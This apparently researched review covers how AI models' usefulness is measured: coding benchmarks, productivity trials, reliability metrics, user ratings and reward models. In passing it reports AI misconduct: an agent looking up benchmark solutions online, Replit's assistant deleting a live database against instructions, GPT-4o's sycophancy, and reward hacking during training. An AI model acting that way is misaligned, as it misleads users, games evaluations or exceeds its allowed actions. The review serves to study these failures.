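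The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers. A change that fails any blocker would not be merged and scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

At release, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. It must therefore have scored roughly 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% covers only tasks chosen for their difficulty, so it does not measure how much of agents' work is usable overall. A team whose issues resemble the easiest third would see a much higher success rate.

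Some blockers are also debatable. One task asked for a new function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the same output. The program behaves correctly, but if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker. A reviewer could have pointed it out in a single comment, but, as in METR's study, the agent got no comments and no second attempt.

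Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer marking errors on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, but the figure comes from their own analysis, and Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin. The benchmark has also changed since June. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent unfairly looked up a solution online, and that version 2.0 has since replaced it on Cognition's leaderboard. The June scores don't show how well the newest models perform.

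Merge decisions are also an imperfect measure of whether code is usable, because they depend on more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make software run faster. Projects merged 41% of the changes written by agents and 80% of those written by people. Most of this gap seems to come from people merging their own work. Someone other than the author merged 39% of agents' changes and 35% of people's. Among changes that no reviewer had approved, projects merged 12% of agents' and 61% of people's.

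Merging did not guarantee that a change worked, either. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the intended improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they gave the maintainer no evidence of improvement. A maintainer's approval is better evidence that code fits the project than a benchmark pass is, but someone still has to measure whether the code does what its author promised.

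There is less public evidence on how well the newest models do everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### Did AI save developers time?

Developers can save time with code that needs some repair, and they can lose time on code that a project accepts if they had to keep correcting the agent. METR studied this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million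 lines of code and had strict standards.

The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, which took two hours on average. For each task, chance decided whether they could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they spent, including revisions after a colleague's review. The effect of AI was

average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

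and came to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Tasks took longer when developers could use AI.

The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. Someone who would have needed 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it but believed it had taken 80. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. People's impressions of how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence, whether they come from a company survey or a developer's unprompted report.

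Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labeling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five of them contributed. Many were specific to this setting, such as the developers' thorough knowledge of their own code. The researchers did not conclude that AI was useless elsewhere, and they thought later models might well speed up the same developers. The 19% figure describes tools that few professionals would choose today.

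### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the raw results in February. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the original developers (confidence interval, 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saved.

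The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that might take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, a saving of 27% overall. If the developer leaves those four out, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

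METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily report how long a task had taken.

METR's view of the direction of the bias assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most, which is open to question after the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the independent analyst TFD (2026), provides some support for this assumption. In the data METR released, AI reduced the time tasks took by about 6% overall, with a reduction of about 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour and about 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help. TFD then assumed that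 half of all tasks were missing and that these had relatively large savings, and arrived at a rough overall saving of 20%. The calculation deliberately used savings toward the high end of those observed, but it can't account for tasks on which AI helps far more than on any in the data.

Giving everyone the same task prevents them from choosing which tasks to submit. In the pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot compared only two models, so it can't show how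 much time either saves compared with no AI, and the result comes from one task with an easily measured goal.

### More code and somewhat more software

Companies can also count what developers produce before and after they adopt AI, though these comparisons usually lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that the company should use AI to double its output within a year. The official measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. The number each active developer submitted rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of the pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

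He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers who did not in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its former level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once. AI may have caused some of it too, for example through automated reviews, so they put the full effect between 1.5 and 2.1 times. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

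Output rose by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. This fits the result of METR's early trial, which took place in large, mature projects.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, the reversal rate would not reflect code that works now but is hard to maintain, and nobody measured what the additional code was worth to customers.

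In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to follow the extra code further toward users. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

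| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that counted commits would report a rise of 180%, while one that counted the versions it released would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and prepare a release, and faster coding doesn't replace that effort. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work, and the two substitute for each other poorly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If both count equally at a given stage, which is a simplification, the formula is

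output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

with code and human work both starting at 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. A better coding model would therefore add little at that stage unless it also reduced the reviewing and other work that people have to do.

Releases are an imperfect measure of value too, since one release can contain more improvements than another. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. It isn't clear from the data whether the additional apps are poor or people need longer to discover good ones. Marketplace data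 also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where an agent could save a great deal of work.

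## What does an average success rate say about repeated or long tasks?

Coding benchmarks usually score a single attempt at each problem, but a company might give an agent the same kind of task hundreds of times a day, or a single task with dozens of steps. Such a company also needs to know the agent's reliability, which is how consistently it succeeds when the same task is repeated or slightly reworded.

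Suppose two agents handle ten types of refund request, and each succeeds 90% of the time overall. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every type, while Agent B always succeeds on nine types and always fails on the tenth. The chance of handling a randomly chosen type correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%, for Agent A and 90% for Agent B.

If tries at the same task are independent, these are the two extremes, and any agent with a 90% average scores between 43% and 90% on this measure. Agent B is easier to manage, because the company can find the type of request it gets wrong and send those requests to a person. With Agent A, any request might fail, so someone has to check all of them.

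### All tries or any try

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k tries succeeds. To estimate them, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

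C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds on five of six tries, a single-try success rate of 83%. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four of the six tries. All 15 include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 consist entirely of successes, so pass^4 is 33%.

A high pass@k is useful if something can pick out the successful try, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. A customer service agent gets only one try at each customer's refund request, so it needs a high pass^k. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that even GPT-4o completed fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks, and its pass^8 on the shopping tasks was below 25%.

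### Errors over many steps

A long task resembles a series of repeated tries, because one bad step can spoil the result. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it gets all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To get all 20 right 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation overstates the problem if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors the agent repairs,

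chance of success over n steps = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors completes 82% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if it repairs none. A programming agent can often repair its errors because a failed test or an error message shows that something is wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' growing ability to do long tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent can't repair an error if nothing reveals it or if the step can't be undone.

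Assuming that errors are independent also exaggerates how often long tasks fail. If an agent gets every step right on half of its 20-step tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, its average per step is still 95%. But it completes about 56% of the tasks, rather than the 36% expected if every step had the same 95% chance of success, because all its errors fall in half of the tasks.

### Easy questions asked 16 times

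Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark of questions that most people find easy, measures consistency directly. The four variants in each of its 136 families might differ in names or in the layout of a picture, but they require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues applied the formulas above to six tries at each question to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four variants four times. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, which is the strictest. The table shows five of the 18 models, including two of the top five.

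| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to Agent B. Its first three scores are almost equal, so it gets the same few questions wrong nearly every time, and asking it again rarely helps. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered correctly 16 times in only about 70% of families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is more like Agent A, and a second try often changes its answer. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came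 from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail the testers had changed.

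More reasoning helped with text much more than with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the strictest measure from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. People, by contrast, did best on the visual candidate questions and worst on mathematics and rule-following. A supervisor who checks only the answers to questions that seem difficult would therefore miss many of the models' mistakes.

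Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while the other three variants caused few errors. A second model may therefore be a poor check on the first.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them the variants or the same question again.

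### How long a task can a model complete?

METR measures the length of task that models can handle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent works. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, has an agent try each one six times, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The curve has roughly this form:

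chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter, which implies a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, the 90% horizon would be about nine minutes and the 99% horizon about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could change the result.

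A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^8 would therefore be at least 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had succeeded half the time on every task.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, the corresponding 80% horizon is about five hours. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If that continues, models will reach an 80% horizon of 27 hours about nine months after reaching a 50% horizon of that length.

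#### How far to trust the horizons

The exact figures are uncertain, particularly for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often only estimated how long a person would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

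The shape of the curve is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased with task length between two and 30 minutes. An 80% horizon in this range, such as GPT-5's, is hard to estimate, because success rates are similar for much shorter and somewhat longer tasks.

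A bigger question is how well METR's tasks represent ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that METR would have measured an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That estimate is probably too high, since he extrapolated it from a different index and it is almost as long as the 50% horizon METR reported two months later. But even a five-hour horizon would be at least 25 times as long as those at OpenAI and Google.

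Much of this gap may come from differences between the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while requests inside a company may depend on earlier conversations or have no clear test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

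pass^k can rise just because a model has become more accurate, so it doesn't separate reliability from accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate them with 12 measures in four areas, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
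- **Robustness** is how much of its accuracy it keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the instructions.
- **Predictability** is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how rarely it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its tries, the consistency of its results is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A, which succeeds on 90% of tries at every task, scores 0.64. Agent B, which always gets the same tenth of requests wrong, scores 1. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

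Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and working with files. The overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

Progress was uneven. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them doesn't help its user find the failures. Recent models were better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Results stayed inconsistent from one run to the next, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse on reworded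 versions of the same instructions.

Very high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be, though. An agent with an average success rate of 70% can have a consistency as low as 0.16, but at 98% its consistency must be at least 0.92. Humanity's First Exam suggests that newer models are more consistent, at least on short questions. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose by only one point, from 96.8% to 97.8%, while the share of families with 16 correct answers rose from 83.4% to 92.4%. The agent study included neither model, so it can't show whether consistency has improved as much on longer tasks.

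### When inconsistency matters

Inconsistency does little harm when a user can easily check an output and try again. If each try has an independent 90% chance of success and the user catches every failure, the user gets a good result within two tries 99% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that human review helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability. Retrying doesn't help with a task the agent always gets wrong, and a weak check misses some failures, such as code that passes its tests but that a maintainer would reject.

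Inconsistency does far more harm when an agent's actions take effect immediately and nobody can reverse them. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and succeeding on another try would not have brought the data back. The threshold rule for errors that do unequal harm applies here too. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act only when its chance of success is above 99%. An average success rate of 99% doesn't show that a particular task meets that threshold, because the rate may be much lower for some kinds of task.

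A company can sometimes avoid the danger by having the agent prepare a deletion or payment for a person to approve. Suppose the task takes ten minutes by hand and checking the agent's version takes one. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the person redoes the rest, the person spends an average of two minutes per task. But after hundreds of correct requests in a row, the person may start approving them without checking them.

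## Do user approval and reward-model accuracy show that a model does what users want?

Measuring an agent's reliability requires defining success, which is hard for a request such as advice about a quarrel with a friend. Developers therefore also ask users which answers they like. Chat apps usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies show two answers side by side and ask the user to choose, and the public site LMArena ranks models by such votes. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users.

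These methods measure approval, which differs from usefulness when people can't tell how much an answer helped them. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down.

### From votes to a reward model

Training a language model can involve far more answers than people could rate, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual method, which assumes that

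probability that people prefer A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on a collection of people's votes, and none agreed with more than 70% of them. Part of the shortfall probably comes from disagreement among the voters, which no model could predict.

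In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people tend to approve of something that doesn't help them, the language model learns to produce more of it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for many ChatGPT users, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

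OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, partly by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

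This can happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 30%, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

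Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch said that its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of its release tests measured it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the model because the test results were good and users had responded well.

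The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later said the launch was "the wrong call". It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

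OpenAI did not publish the test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The users in the A/B test may have sincerely liked the model, since a compliment is pleasant the first time. But a short test can't detect annoyance that grows with use or harm that users never notice.

### Do people prefer answers that serve them worse?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to a version that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. The endorsing version sided with users about as often as leading commercial models do. People who talked to it felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher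 in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

Nobody could check who was right in these conversations, so it's unclear whether endorsement did harm. But Cheng and colleagues ran two further experiments with 1,605 people, using conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsement had similar effects. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so they can't show whether people like praise or just dislike criticism.

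People may not notice that a chatbot is too agreeable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs. The students used a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected those ideas for the other. They did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The study may have been too small to detect a difference in ratings, though it was large enough to detect one in performance.

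*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. In its experiment, participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. If a user guesses that the rule is "even numbers" and a chatbot offers only even numbers as examples, every example fits the guess, and the user becomes more confident without having tested it. An ordinary chatbot, not instructed to flatter, made participants less likely to find the rule than random examples did, yet their confidence still rose.

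A much broader experiment found that sycophantic advice can help. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much tax somebody owes. Participants said which way they leaned, then decided either unaided or after chatting with an AI. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. But it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart.

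Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning. The share of favorable considerations rose to 77%, and the chatbot no longer brought people measurably closer together. People rated it slightly lower than the standard chatbot, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. Among 102 other models, there was no trend toward more sycophancy since 2024.

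These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared endorsement with disapproval in quarrels where people badly want to be right. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with not using one, and even a biased chatbot can mention facts the user had missed. Users may like some agreement without always wanting more, which would limit how much companies gain by adding flattery. Still, a change that removed the chatbot's measurable effect on decisions hardly affected its ratings.

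Ratings from everyday use are also mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations in which an AI model might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average when the model had actually distorted value judgments or actions, but above average when it had distorted beliefs about reality. People who have come to believe something false may see no reason to complain. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they can't show which answers users liked or how they would have rated a better answer.

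### Ratings that follow expectations

What people have heard about a model also affects how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models. The tasks were to reproduce a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Participants first read a page supposedly about their model, but for two-thirds of them it described a better or worse model from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

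Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it. Changes in people's opinions of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of the work did not predict these changes.

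GPT-5 graded the work, and it agreed only modestly with human graders, who agreed only modestly with one another. Noisy grades can hide a real relationship, so quality may affect people's opinions more than the study suggests. Morabito and colleagues extend their warning to leaderboards based on users' votes. But LMArena hides the models' names until after the vote, which should remove much of the effect unless voters recognize a model by its style. The warning applies more strongly to ratings inside a product whose name users know.

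Preference data are still the most direct evidence of what people want, especially on matters of taste such as tone or length. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings can also detect real progress. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, who did not know which model they were using, found GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o. Ratings are least informative when users can't judge the answer, as when the students could not see that a chatbot was confirming their mistakes.

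### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Training with a reward model could go badly even if people's votes reflected exactly what was good for them and the model ranked every pair of answers correctly, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed.

Suppose a language model gives a good, fair or poor answer to a request, each a third of the time, and two reward models score the answers as follows.

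| | Good answer | Fair answer | Poor answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 |

In a simple form of RLHF, the strength of the push toward an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

The average reward is 0.50 in both rows. Reward model 1 therefore pushes the language model toward the good answer with a strength of 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003. Reward model 2 pushes toward it with a strength of 1/3 × 0.40, or about 0.133, which is 40 times as strong. Reward model 2 ranks the fair and poor answers in the wrong order, but this does little harm at first because it pushes the language model away from both.

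Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by 40 would solve the problem in this example. Developers often put rewards on a common scale, but a reward model may use most of that scale to separate reasonable answers from nonsense. If the language model never writes nonsense, its answers all get nearly the same reward.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared difference between the reward of an answer the language model writes and its average reward. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to

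1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. They also proved that, for any starting language model, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate one gives a single very good answer a far higher reward than every other answer and gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong. The best reward model can also differ between language models, because rewards that separate one model's typical answers may not separate another's. The proofs assume exact, very small training steps, and the comparisons between reward models also assume a simplified language model.

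Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, to represent people's true preferences. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Pythia improved much more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones, none of which correctly ranked more than 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers. Early in training, Pythia also improved faster with an imperfect reward model than with ArmoRM itself.

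After one pass through the training data, reward variance correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, while accuracy on Pythia's own answers correlated at −0.28. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, including the one with squeezed scores, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

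A reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. A language model trained for long enough with an inaccurate reward model may learn to write answers that get high scores without being good, which is called reward hacking. In another of the experiments, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate. The scores it gave rose the most during training, but the answers did not improve to match.

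Some reward-model errors even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can stall on mediocre answers that the language model already writes often. A reward model that scores these answers too low can speed up the move toward better ones, but an ordinary accuracy score counts this error the same as any other.

### Do reward benchmarks predict the quality of the trained model?

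The answer depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without any further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers to each request. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick one correct answer out of four.

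Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for RLHF, where the benchmark was much less informative. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50% to 69% produced similarly good language models. Some of the top scorers did much worse, mainly because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. The researchers concluded that a high score is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model.

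Best-of-N sampling is easier to predict because only the order of the scores matters. With reward model 1 from the example above, it would select the good answer whenever one was available, even though that answer's score is only 0.01 higher. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

Two reward models can also have nearly the same accuracy for different reasons. Lai and colleagues studied reward models that explain each choice in words. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, ranked 87.9% and 88.5% of pairs from RewardBench 2 correctly. When the researchers used each to train the same language model, it kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its average test score collapsed even though its rewards kept rising.

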